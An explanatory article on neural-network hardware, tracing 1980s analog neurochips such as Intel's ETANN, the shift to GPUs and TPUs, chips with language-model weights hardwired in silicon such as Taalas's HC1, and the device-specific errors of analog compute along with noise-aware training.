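A 1989 article quoted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributed the revival of neural networks to cheap memory, more computer power and better learning rules. All three helped software, but the revival also led to many special-purpose machines. Reetuparna Das, writing for the blog Computer Architecture Today, lists 17 from the United States, Europe and Japan, excluding those already in a similar table from 1988. Their makers intended them for familiar uses, including translation, speech and image recognition, and self-driving cars. A few used light, with arrays of LEDs sending signals to arrays of light sensors.

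Intel announced the 80170, or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), in 1989. The chip had 64 analog neurons and 10,240 synapses, the connections that hold the weights. According to the Computer History Museum, the project began with a recruiting trip to the California Institute of Technology in the winter of 1987–88, where the chip designer Carver Mead got an Intel engineer excited about neural networks. On the flight home, the engineer was already planning to try them with Intel's rewritable memory technology.

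Each of ETANN's neurons took 128 inputs. These connections used 8,192 of the chip's synapses, and the other 2,048 supplied biases. The chip stored its weights as electric charge trapped in memory cells, so they lasted without power. Each neuron passed its weighted sum through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve built into the circuit. Customers trained the network with a kit attached to a PC. This setup could calculate the weights entirely in software or use chip-in-the-loop training, in which the chip computed the outputs.

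Bell Labs' ANNA chip multiplied in analog form but exchanged digital numbers with the rest of the system. "Application of the ANNA Neural Network Chip to High-Speed Character Recognition" (Säckinger and colleagues, 1992) describes using it to run a network with 136,000 connections that read handwritten digits. The chip handled 1,000 characters a second. Its error rate was about 5%, essentially the same as that of a simulation using 32-bit numbers.

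Other chips were digital throughout. Intel's Ni1000, developed with the company Nestor, classified an input by comparing it with stored examples. CNAPS, from Adaptive Solutions, put 64 small processors on a chip and sent the same command to all of them at once. Siemens built SYNAPSE-1 around chips for multiplying matrices. CNAPS and SYNAPSE-1 were sold as neurocomputers, but they loaded their weights as data, so a network on either was a software implementation.

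### The forecast of 1993

In 1993, Thorson, Warthman and Holler described a musical instrument based on ETANN in *A Neural-Network Audio Synthesizer*, an article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. They predicted in the opening paragraph that "within the next decade we'll likely see more neural nets in hardware than software". They reasoned that uses such as control systems needed more computing power than software could provide. Mark Holler had a stake in the forecast because he managed Intel's neural-network products, but his co-authors didn't work for Intel.

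The instrument was a good argument for analog hardware. The builders fed the chip's outputs back into its inputs until the circuit oscillated, which produced sounds like heartbeats, gongs and porpoises. They thought no digital computer of the time could simulate the circuit, so they would have to build it to find out what it would do. At some settings even the instrument could not repeat a sound, because random electrical noise started the oscillations.

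Noise was more of a problem when Thorson and colleagues played recorded music through the chip. The noise on a neuron's summing wires was only about 50 millionths of a volt, but the chip amplified it about a thousand times. They solved this by connecting each audio signal to nine inputs, which made the signal nine times stronger relative to the noise. A chip with 128 inputs can take only 14 signals connected this way.

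The forecast turned out to be wrong, and the most obvious possible reason is **low precision**. ETANN's weights were precise to at least 6 bits, or 64 levels. Suppose those levels run from −2 to 1.9375 in steps of 0.0625. The weight 0.9 in the tiny network becomes 0.875, the output for (1, 0) is 0.375, and the slope of the squared error towards a target of 0.6 is −0.45. A training step of one hundredth of that size would raise the weight to 0.8795, but the nearest level is still 0.875, so the weight doesn't change however often the step is repeated. A trainer can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on a computer and sending rounded values to the chip, but then she still needs the computer.

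But low precision can't fully explain why software replaced these machines. The Bell Labs chip used 6-bit weights and read digits about as well as the full-precision simulation, so coarse weights were good enough for running a trained network. CNAPS and SYNAPSE-1 also disappeared, even though they were digital and so had no analog noise.

**Faster ordinary processors** made all of these machines less competitive. Intel rated ETANN at about 2 billion multiplications and additions a second, far beyond any PC of 1989. By 2003, when the forecast came due, a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4 had a theoretical peak of about 6 billion. PC owners got that improvement by replacing their computers, and their old programs still ran. Neurochip makers had to design new chips to keep their lead, and their customers then had to adapt their networks to the new chips.

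Enough customers would have made that affordable, but the market was small. The Computer History Museum describes neural networks of the time as more or less a dead end commercially, and the use it mentions for ETANN is an attempt to guide a missile. John C. Dvorak, a personal computing columnist, thought even Intel's staff had no idea what to do with the chip. The museum wrote its retrospective to mark Holler's gift of two of the chips, but still acknowledges that they found little use.

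Building a particular network into a circuit was risky because algorithms kept changing. During the 1990s many researchers turned to other methods, such as support vector machines, which did not use the sigmoid neurons built into these chips. Networks also grew. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network of 1998, had about 60,000 trainable weights, roughly six times as many as ETANN could hold.

The small market seems the most important of these causes, because the others would have mattered less to a company that could afford a new chip every year or two. This judgement is based on the pattern of failures, since nobody has measured the causes separately. It also fits what happened next, when neural networks got fast chips that customers in a different market had paid for.

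### Chips that load any network

Graphics processors (GPUs) sold in large numbers to people who played computer games. The chips were good at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which neural networks also need. From 2007, Nvidia's CUDA software let programmers write general calculations for its GPUs in a version of the C language. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012), by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, described a network, later known as AlexNet, trained in five to six days on two gaming GPUs. AlexNet's error rate in a leading image-recognition contest was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. It had about 60 million weights, enough to fill nearly 6,000 ETANN chips.

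| System | Date | Trainable weights | What held them | How a weight changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNARC | 1951 | 40 | Knob positions | A clutch turned the knob |
| Mark I | 1960 | 512 | Potentiometer shafts | A motor turned the shaft |
| ETANN | 1989 | 10,240, biases included | Charge in memory cells | Voltage pulses altered the charge |
| AlexNet on two GPUs | 2012 | About 60 million | Numbers in memory | A program stored a new number |

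AlexNet also shows why programmability mattered. Its designers replaced the traditional S-shaped curve with the max(0, ·) rule. In their test, a smaller network reached the same error rate six times faster with this rule than with an S-shaped curve. On a GPU, the change took a few lines of code. ETANN's users could make its S-shaped curve steeper or shallower, but the circuit fixed its basic shape.

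Google designed its TPU specifically for neural networks, as the makers of the neurochips had done with theirs. Jouppi and colleagues, in "In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" (2017), report that Google had projected in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force it to double its data centres. Google was therefore an assured customer for its own chip, whereas Intel had lacked one in 1989. The first TPUs went into use in 2015. Each had 65,536 multipliers for 8-bit numbers, which were precise enough for running trained networks. The TPUs still took their weights from memory and their instructions from an ordinary computer. Jouppi and colleagues tested them on six networks, covering three kinds of architecture, that represented 95% of the neural-network work in Google's data centres.

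None of the six was a transformer, because Google researchers only introduced that architecture in 2017. They trained the first transformers on eight Nvidia GPUs that were already on sale. If the industry had standardised on chips with the favoured network of 2012 or 2015 built in, the researchers would have had to wait for new chips or use slower hardware.

Thorson and colleagues were half right. Large networks did outgrow ordinary processors, and most now run on hardware that companies design or adapt for them. But the networks themselves stayed in software, and the hardware that succeeded does fast arithmetic for whatever network a program describes.

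### Did anyone choose software because it was easier to inspect?

No source shows that ease of inspection helped software replace hardware. When Rosenblatt explained the advantages of simulation, he praised the freedom to change a network's design, and the later histories are about speed, precision and the lack of uses. Hardware builders did want to see inside their networks. SNARC had lights that showed where the rats were, and the Mark I came with a voltmeter for reading stored values. The difficulty of seeing inside may have put some people off hardware, but nobody seems to have recorded it as a reason.

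Backpropagation uses a network's hidden activations for training and keeps them in memory, where a researcher can also print them. A person can likewise read any weight that a program can change. Researchers who chose computers for flexibility and speed therefore also got networks they could inspect. Companies that have now returned to fixing weights in silicon have to design that access into their chips.

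## How is a language model built into a chip?

Designers fix a language model's weights in silicon mainly to avoid fetching them from memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide the model's work into prefill and decode. During prefill, the processor handles all the tokens of the user's prompt together. During decode, it writes the answer and has to read the model's weights again for every token.

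A GPU's processor has far too little memory of its own to hold a large model's weights, so they sit in separate memory chips beside it. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), this leaves the processor's arithmetic units idle much of the time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from July 2024, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H100 GPU can read 3,350 GB a second from its memory, so it can read all the weights about 209 times a second. Because each token requires reading all the weights, a single user can get at most about 209 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is.

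Rounding the weights to 4 bits raises the limit to about 840. Operators also use batching, in which the GPU fetches a weight once and applies it to many users' conversations, but this doesn't give any single user a faster answer. Cerebras and Groq instead kept the weights on the chip in SRAM, a fast kind of memory, but Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew this memory and both companies had to add external memory.

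SRAM takes up a lot of space because each bit normally needs six transistors, which let the chip rewrite it at any time. A designer who gives up the ability to rewrite the weights can store them in much less space.

### Inside HC1

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled HC1, a chip with a Llama model hardwired into it, in February 2026. HC1 stores the model's weights in mask ROM. A factory builds a chip in layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above, and prints each layer by shining light through a patterned plate called a photomask. In a mask ROM, the photomask's pattern encodes the data. The simplest mask ROM is a grid of transistors in which a connected transistor stands for 1 and an unconnected one for 0.

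Eight billion weights at 4 bits each come to 32 billion bits, or 4 GB. Storing them in ordinary SRAM would take 192 billion transistors. HC1 has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. Its area is close to the largest that current equipment can print in one piece.

The weights are a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, but the company's announcement, *The path to ubiquitous AI*, doesn't give the proportions. Bajic, the chief executive of Taalas, explains in it that the company created its own format because no standard one existed for such short numbers when the design began. He admits that rounding the weights to so few bits makes the model's answers somewhat worse than on a GPU.

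When HC1 processes a token, its activations pass through the hardwired weights of one layer after another. Two kinds of data can't be hardwired, and HC1 keeps both in SRAM. One is the attention cache. For each token, a transformer computes lists of numbers called keys and values, and the cache stores them so that they don't have to be recomputed for later tokens. The cache differs between conversations and grows with each token. By Patel and Singh's figures, the 8-billion-weight Llama needs 537 megabytes of cache for about 4,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. In the Hardwired-Neurons design by Liu and colleagues, 320 megabytes of SRAM take up 136 square millimetres. At that density, Llama's cache would fill more than a quarter of HC1, so a chip like this has to store each number in fewer bits or keep conversations fairly short.

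The SRAM also holds adapters, usually low-rank adapters (LoRAs). A LoRA is a pair of narrow matrices, and the chip adds their combined output to the output of a fixed matrix. A fixed matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has only 131,072. In the tiny XOR network, an adapter could compute 0.1·h2 and add it to y. The network would then behave as if the weight 1.1 were 1.2, although the weight in the wiring would still be 1.1.

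### What Taalas keeps secret

Bajic told The Next Platform that one transistor in Taalas's ROM can store a 4-bit weight and also do the multiplication, and that the method is fully digital. Taalas has not explained how the multiplication works, and Bajic said the company doesn't want to publicize it.

There is at least one way the claim could be true, although even a simple multiplier needs dozens of transistors. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so an input has only 16 possible products, however many thousands of weights it is multiplied by. A circuit could compute all 16 products once and put each on its own wire. Each weight would then need only one transistor, connected to the wire with the right product, and the choice of wire would store the weight. It is only a guess that HC1 works this way. It is also unclear how a 4-bit transistor fits a chip whose weights have 3 or 6 bits,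 though a 6-bit weight could be made of two 3-bit halves.

The Next Platform counted 14 patent filings under Bajic's name, so some of the method may already be public. The company's announcement also leaves out the amount of SRAM, which weights use 6 bits, and whether a customer can read the activations.

### How fast is it?

Taalas measured about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, with a prompt and an answer of about 1,000 tokens each. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000 from the outlet's own test of the public chatbot. This is good evidence for the speed, but the test didn't cover power consumption or cost. For the same model, heise online lists 1,936 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 916 on SambaNova's and 609 on Groq's, all measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It also lists about 230 on Nvidia's H200, based on Nvidia's own data.

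HC1's advantage over a GPU is largest when the comparison is speed for one user. A GPU operator would rarely give a whole GPU to one person, and a GPU's total output is many times higher when it serves a large batch of users. Batching also narrows the gap in energy use. Taalas puts the power of an HC1 card at about 200 watts, which at 17,000 tokens a second is 0.012 joules per token. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for the newest GPU memory imply that reading 16 GB of weights takes about 0.4 joules. Using 4-bit weights reduces that to 0.1 joules, and sharing each read among a batch of ten users reduces it to 0.01 joules per token. The GPU also uses energy for arithmetic and for each user's cache, so HC1 may well use less energy overall, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on how the operator runs the GPU.

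Taalas also says that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as competing hardware and uses a tenth of the power. Nobody outside the company has published measurements to check these claims.

### Weights made of wire

Liu and colleagues' design from 2025, the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit, stores no weights in transistors at all. It is meant for GPT-oss 120B. A typical unit in this model adds up 2,880 weighted inputs, and since a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, many inputs share the same one. Suppose five inputs have the weights 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2. Then

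2·x1 + 3·x2 + 2·x3 + 3·x4 + 2·x5 = 2·(x1 + x3 + x5) + 3·(x2 + x4)

The left side needs five multiplications and the right side needs two. In the chip design, every unit has 16 regions, one for each possible weight, and a metal wire connects each input to the region for its weight. The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so each region only counts how many of its wires carry a 1. Sixteen small multipliers then multiply each count by its region's weight, and an adder sums the results. To change the weight of x1 from 2 to 3, the designer would move the end of its wire from the region for 2 to the region for 3.

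Liu and colleagues put these wires in metal layers 8 to 11, above the transistors, to save money on photomasks. They estimate that a straightforward hardwired version of the model would need more than 200 different chips. A full set of masks for their 5-nanometre process costs about $30 million, so the masks alone would cost over $6 billion. Sorting the inputs by weight shrinks the design to 16 chips. These chips differ only in their upper wiring, so they can share 60 of the 70 masks, including all the most expensive ones. The estimate for masks then falls to $65 million. With other one-time costs, such as design work, the first version would cost $184 million and each later set of weights $44.3 million.

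**The performance figures come from simulation rather than a physical chip.** Liu and colleagues wrote the main circuits in a hardware description language, used commercial software to lay them out for a 5-nanometre process, and simulated their timing and power. The layout passed the standard checks required before manufacture, which makes the area estimate fairly believable, but a working chip could still be slower, hotter or harder to manufacture than expected.

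The simulated system produces 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times as many as an H100. It works on up to 216 conversations at once, which is about 1,160 tokens a second for each. The comparison implies that the real H100 produced only 45 tokens a second, which is slow. An H100 would reach about 56 even if it read all the model's weights for each token, and it can read far fewer, because GPT-oss uses only 4 of the 128 blocks of weights called "experts" in each layer for any one token. The true advantage is probably much smaller than 5,555 times.

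### How much does fixing the weights save?

HC1 and the design by Liu and colleagues differ from a GPU in many ways besides their fixed weights, so comparing them with a GPU doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the weights. The October 2026 study *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* comes closer, because it compares fixed and programmable versions of the same small image generators. The circuits are for superconducting electronics, which work only at very low temperatures. The study measures their size in Josephson junctions, which replace transistors as switches.

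For one stage of a network, the programmable version needs 6 to 8 times as much circuitry as the hardwired version, even without counting the memory for its weights. This ratio is close to the range given earlier for complete networks. Each weight in these circuits acts as a threshold to compare with a random number. If the threshold never changes, the design software can remove most of the comparison circuit, but a programmable chip has to keep all of it.

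These numbers come from design software and a cost model, for networks that draw handwritten digits only 8 pixels wide. Memory is also unusually expensive in superconducting electronics, so the ratio for an ordinary silicon chip could be quite different. Still, Liu and colleagues estimate that there is also a saving in ordinary silicon, sixfold on each multiplier.

### What a new model costs

To put a different model on HC1, Taalas changes only two metal layers. The chip has more than 100 layers in total, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). In the announcement, Bajic promises working hardware two months after Taalas receives a model it has never seen. SiliconANGLE instead gives two months as the time to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, so manufacturing would take additional time.

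HC1 can't settle this, because Taalas had to design the whole chip as well as add the model in the 19 months between the release of Llama 3.1 and that of HC1. In a short note on the launch, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, Willison (2026) guessed from the plan to switch to 4-bit weights that new models have "quite a long lead time". A second model on the same chip would be a proper test, and Bajic announced one, a medium-sized reasoning model, for spring 2026.

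Paresh Kharya, the company's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customised chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that ratio, chips for a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $10 million. But a buyer who already has the trained model would compare that $10 million with the cost of loading the model onto GPUs, which is almost nothing, so the chips would have to recover the $10 million through lower running costs.

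Suppose a new model's chips cost $10 million to prepare and then save 5 cents on every million tokens. The operator breaks even after 200 trillion tokens. One HC1 card running day and night at 17,000 tokens a second produces about 536 billion tokens a year, so about 370 cards would reach that total in a year. If a better model replaces this one after three months, the operator needs about 1,500 cards to break even.

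The 5 cents is an assumption, and Taalas's figures suggest it could be more. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives about 0.75 cents per million tokens for HC1, compared with the 10 cents that Cerebras charged for the same model. However, Cerebras's figure is a customer price, and Taalas had announced no price for the chip. Electricity would be a small part of either figure. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an HC1 card uses less than 0.05 cents of electricity per million tokens, so the cost per token depends almost entirely on the price of the chips and how heavily they are used.

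Larger models also need more chips. HC1 holds 8 billion weights, and Taalas expects its second-generation chip, HC2, to hold 20 billion. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights, would need 34 HC2 chips, each with its own pair of customised layers. Taalas reports a speed of about 12,000 tokens a second for this model, but The Kaitchup notes that the figure comes from a simulation.

### The sale to AMD

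AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own Instinct GPUs in complete systems. AMD announced on 17 November that the deal had closed, according to *AMD-Aktie* (2026), a report for German investors, and DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* also describes the purchase as complete.

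AMD hasn't published a price for Taalas. The Russian report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* puts it at up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion depends on conditions that it doesn't describe. Capital's Romanian report *AMD cumpără Taalas pentru 2,9 miliarde de dolari* gives the same total. That is a large sum for a company that had spent $30 million developing its first product with a team of 24. The price shows that AMD takes hardwired models seriously, but AMD may have wanted the engineers and patents as much as HC1.

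HC2, the second generation, does not seem to have come out yet. The reports of the completed purchase don't mention it, and *AMD-Aktie* says AMD has given no date for its first products with the technology. Bajic had planned to deploy HC2 in the winter with a frontier model, one of the most capable available, so it was not yet late in November. HC2 is supposed to replace the 3-bit format with standard 4-bit numbers.

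### Models change faster than chips

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said a month before the company bought Taalas that GPUs would keep most of the market because they can run newly developed models, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Buys Toronto AI Chip Startup Taalas*. A hardwired chip like HC1 can't switch to a newer model. According to heise online, the model built into HC1 was already quite old for the industry when the chip launched, and a rounded version of it runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer.

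The Next Platform disagrees, arguing that major releases are becoming less frequent and that users grow attached to particular models. Many users complained when OpenAI moved them to GPT-5. The point about users is fair, but an operator can also keep an old model on GPUs and change it there if someone finds a fault.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, over three years, their design would do 12.65 times as much work per dollar as a group of H100s if the weights never changed, and 8.57 times as much if they changed once a year. Annual updates would therefore remove about a third of the advantage. Each update would cost $44.3 million, so monthly updates would cost over $500 million a year. These estimates cover only new weights for the same architecture, and they depend on simulated speeds that look too favourable.

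A new architecture is harder to handle, because it can require changes to the circuits that the customised layers connect. Ma and Patterson list several recent changes that affect the hardware, including models with many experts, long chains of reasoning before an answer, and much longer prompts.

Long prompts are especially difficult because **hardwiring the weights doesn't shrink the attention cache**. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, Patel and Singh calculate that a 16-bit cache would take up 17.2 GB at 128,000 tokens, more than the model's own weights at the same precision. The processor has to read that cache again for every new token. The cache would not fit in HC1's SRAM, and HC1 has no external memory of the kind GPUs use. Liu and colleagues give each of their 16 chips such memory for the overflow, so long conversations would again require fetching data from outside the chip.

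Ma and Patterson favour a less drastic way to benefit from weights that rarely change, which is to store them in high-bandwidth flash, a stacked version of the memory in phones and memory cards. It could hold about ten times as much as today's GPU memory and deliver data about as fast. Flash wears out if a computer rewrites it too often, and it is slow to begin each read, so the attention cache would have to stay in ordinary memory. Flash suits weights because an operator might replace them only every few weeks or months. The operator could still load a new model as a file.

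## Why is an analog network tied to its own device?

Analog chips made to the same design differ slightly from each other, so weights that work well on one chip can fail on another. By contrast, a factory can make thousands of copies of a hardwired digital chip, all with identical weights.

### Multiplying with currents

In the crossbar described earlier, Ohm's law does the multiplying. The currents in each column add up because of Kirchhoff's current law, by which the current leaving a junction equals the total current entering it. If V1 is the voltage on the first row and G1 is the conductance of the cell where that row meets a given column, the current at the end of the column is

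I = G1·V1 + G2·V2 + … + Gn·Vn

The circuit computes one unit's weighted sum, using voltages for inputs and conductances for weights. On the earlier scale, where 0.1 volt and 100 microsiemens each stand for 1, the input (1, 1) makes the x1 and x2 cells of h2 in the tiny network pass 10 microamps each. The x1 cell is on the negative side, so the circuit subtracts its current from the x2 cell's. The result is zero only if the two cells match exactly.

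Analog designs for language models are usually part digital. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM, assumes a machine in which converters turn each input number into a voltage and each column's current back into a number. Digital circuits apply the activation function and compute attention, which multiplies activations by each other and so has no fixed weights to store in an array. Large matrices also have to be split across several arrays. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates arrays of 512 by 512. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need 64 of them, and digital logic would add up their partial results.

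### Where the errors come from

Conductances miss their targets, fluctuate and drift. To get close to a target, a chip sets a cell, reads it and corrects it several times, but some error always remains. Temperature also shifts the conductances, and the wires use up part of the voltage. Drift is a particular problem in phase-change memory, which stores a value by changing how much of the material in each cell is crystalline.

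Manufacturing variation also affects the circuits around the cells. Afroz, Sayem and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sensitivity of Analog Artificial Neural Network Models to Process Variation*, describe neuron circuits that should all apply the same S-shaped curve, but on real chips the curves differ in height and steepness, and their midpoints are off centre.

The converters add rounding errors. A 4-bit converter has only 16 levels, and the designer has to choose what range they cover. Over a range from −2 to 2, the levels are 0.25 apart, so a value of 0.09 becomes 0. A range from −0.5 to 0.5 puts the levels 0.0625 apart, but then a value of 1.04 becomes roughly 0.5. More levels would solve both problems, but Büchel and colleagues note that the power and chip area of analog circuits grow exponentially with precision. According to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts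 Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026), converter errors and programming errors outweigh the other kinds of noise.

Not all of these errors tie a network to its device. *ASSERT* (2026), a study of image generators on analog hardware, uses measurements from several chips to model a multiplication as

y = x(W + e) + n

where W is the intended weights, e is the error in the stored weights and n is noise in the output. The noise n is different for every multiplication, so anyone can average it away by running the same input many times. The error e stays the same for as long as that copy of the network is in use, and **another chip programmed from the same file has a different e**.

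Engineers can correct some of the error e afterwards. If every conductance in a layer has fallen by a tenth, multiplying the layer's output by 1/0.9 restores it. Calibration can also correct a column whose results are always too high by the same factor. Neither method can undo thousands of unrelated errors in individual cells.

### The tiny network on an imperfect device

Suppose an engineer programs the tiny network into an analog device and the four hidden-layer weights miss their targets. The 1 and −1 into h1 become 0.98 and −1.07, and the −1 and 1 into h2 become −0.95 and 1.04. The output weights and the bias are exact:

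h1 = max(0, 0.98·x1 − 1.07·x2)

h2 = max(0, −0.95·x1 + 1.04·x2)

y = 0.9·h1 + 1.1·h2 − 0.5

| x1 | x2 | h1, software | h1, device | h2, software | h2, device | y, software | y, device | Answer on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.382 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.6 | 0.644 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.5 | −0.401 | no |

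The device gives all four correct answers, so checking only its answers would reveal no error. But for the input (1, 1), h2 is 0.09 instead of exactly 0 as in the software version, because the two currents that should have cancelled are now 10.4 and 9.5 microamps.

An inspector who had studied only the software version could have written down the rule that h2 is above zero only when x2 is on and x1 is off. This rule holds for the file but not for the device. A second device might break a different rule. If its weights into h1 are 1.05 and −0.97 and those into h2 are −1.03 and 0.98, then for (1, 1) h1 comes out at 0.08, while h2 stays at 0. The second device's answers are also all correct.

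An inspector could treat anything below 0.5 as "off", and the rule would hold on both devices. That works here because the errors are small and there is only one hidden layer, but in a language model errors pass through dozens of layers. In *Attention Under Attack*, Rahman and Qian found that the parts of a trained transformer most sensitive to analog noise are the matrices that produce queries, keys and values. These are the lists of numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on and what it takes from them. Inspectors often examine both to find out why a model gave an answer.

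### Fitting the weights to one device

One way to deal with a device's errors is to train the network on the device itself. In chip-in-the-loop training, which ETANN's kit already offered, a computer adjusts the weights according to the errors in the chip's outputs.

Afroz and colleagues tested how well a network's weights work when moved to a different device. They picked three chips at random from a batch of 40 and used small networks, with two to six hidden neurons, to separate two groups of points. The networks were over 95% accurate in software. When the team loaded the same weights onto the chips, accuracy ranged from 31% to 61% and averaged 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy also fell by 30% to 50% when they trained a network on one chip and moved its weights to another. Adjusting the second chip's neurons to match the first chip's brought accuracy back to only about 75%.

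Training each chip separately reached the target of 95% but was slow, with one chip needing 1,873 passes through the data. Starting from another chip's weights, and first training each neuron to match its counterpart on that chip, cut this to 400. Adjusting the neurons beforehand and choosing the best-matched ones cut it to 36. The old weights were therefore useless without further training, but still a good starting point. However, this method requires recording the output of every neuron on the first chip while that chip still works.

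These measurements come from real hardware, which is rare in this field, but the conditions were difficult. The chips' transistors run at extremely low power, where small manufacturing differences have large effects, and the software training did not account for errors.

Chip-in-the-loop training gets harder as networks grow, because the chip supplies outputs but no gradients. A trainer can change each weight slightly, one at a time, and measure the effect, but that takes seven measurements per step for the tiny network and 8 billion for a small language model. Wright and Onodera (2021) proposed a compromise called physics-aware training in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, which *Nature* published in 2022. The device does the forward pass, and a software model of the device, which only has to be roughly accurate, supplies the gradients for the backward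 pass.

For the input (1, 0), the imperfect device gives 0.382. If the trainer again wants 0.6, the slope of the squared error with respect to the output is 2 × (0.382 − 0.6) = −0.436. In the software twin h1 is 1, so the slope for the output weight 0.9 is also −0.436. The true value is −0.427, because h1 on the device is 0.98. The twin's slope therefore makes the step slightly too large, but the direction is correct, and the next forward pass on the device measures whatever error is left.

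Training in software alone would stop at an output weight of 1.1, which gives 0.6 in software but 0.578 on the device. With the device in the loop, training continues until the weight is about 1.122 and the device's output is 0.6. On the second device, where h1 is 1.05, this better-fitted weight gives 0.678. The plain software weight would have given 0.655 there, which is closer to the target. **Fitting the weights to one device made them worse for the other.**

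Physics-aware training also works on devices that look nothing like a neural network. *Training physical networks like neural networks* describes experiments with light pulses in a crystal, an electronic oscillator and a vibrating metal plate. The plate transforms its input according to its physics, not through a designed matrix multiplication, and training adjusts the settings people can control. An inspector who opened up such a device would have no list of units and weights to look for.

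These methods are still far from being able to train language models. *Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), a review in *Nature*, reports that analog networks of this broad kind remain small laboratory demonstrations, and that no training method for them has matched backpropagation on large models. A preprint of the review describes an ideal method, which would need no mathematical model of the device, would save time and energy during training, and would tolerate differences between copies or correct them with little effort. Momeni and colleagues judge that no known method fully achieves any of these goals.

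### Training one set of weights for many devices

Retraining a large model on every chip would be impractical. The alternative is noise-aware training, also called hardware-aware training, which adds random errors to the weights while the model is trained in software. The errors change at every step, so the network can't come to depend on any particular set of them.

The tiny network shows why adding random errors during training helps. Suppose training had left both output weights at 0.51. In software the network would still compute XOR, with y = 0.01 for both "yes" inputs. On the imperfect device, the input (1, 0) would give 0.51 × 0.98 − 0.5 = −0.0002, a "no". Ordinary training based only on right and wrong answers would leave these weights unchanged, because the software network already gets every answer right. With random errors added, the network would give wrong answers on many training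 steps, and training would push the weights up to a safer level.

Büchel and colleagues applied the idea to two language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. During each forward pass they changed every weight to

noisy weight = weight + g × (largest weight in its group) × r

where r is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each group is the set of weights that feeds one output. A value of 0.02 to 0.03 for g worked best. For the tiny network's hidden units this would mean typical errors of 2 or 3 hundredths, somewhat smaller than those on the imperfect device.

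The models' original training data was unavailable, so each original model generated text, and its noisy version was trained on that text to reproduce the original's next-token probabilities. Results improved up to about 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the original training took. The noisy versions performed about as well as models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations on digital hardware.

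Karfakis and Gupta tried to avoid the retraining by changing how the calculation is laid out on the array without changing its result. An array uses one scale for all its weights, so the largest weight determines how far a given error in conductance shifts each weight. If conductances are off by 1% of the full range and the largest weight is 10, every weight is off by about 0.1, including the small ones. They therefore mix the weights so that no single one is very large, and undo the mixing digitally afterwards. For two outputs, the array can compute their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Outputs of 1 and 0 then become 0.71 and 0.71, and repeating the operation turns them back into 1 and 0. In one of the models they measured, this kind of mixing reduced the largest weights by a factor of 2.5 relative to the typical ones.

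Karfakis and Gupta compared their method with IBM's under IBM's assumptions. The figures are average accuracy on a set of benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Unmodified | Noise-aware training (Büchel and colleagues) | No retraining (Karfakis and Gupta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9 | 79.7 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4 | 45.5 | 42.8 |

Unmodified models can do much worse than this on other hardware. In a simulation of a different memory technology with 6-bit converters, one day after programming, accuracy for the larger model Phi-4 fell from 74.4% to 27.0%, close to random guessing. The mixing method brought it back to 72.2%. With this method, the chip's cells hold mixtures of the original weights, so someone who measured the cells would have to undo the mixing before comparing the values with the file.

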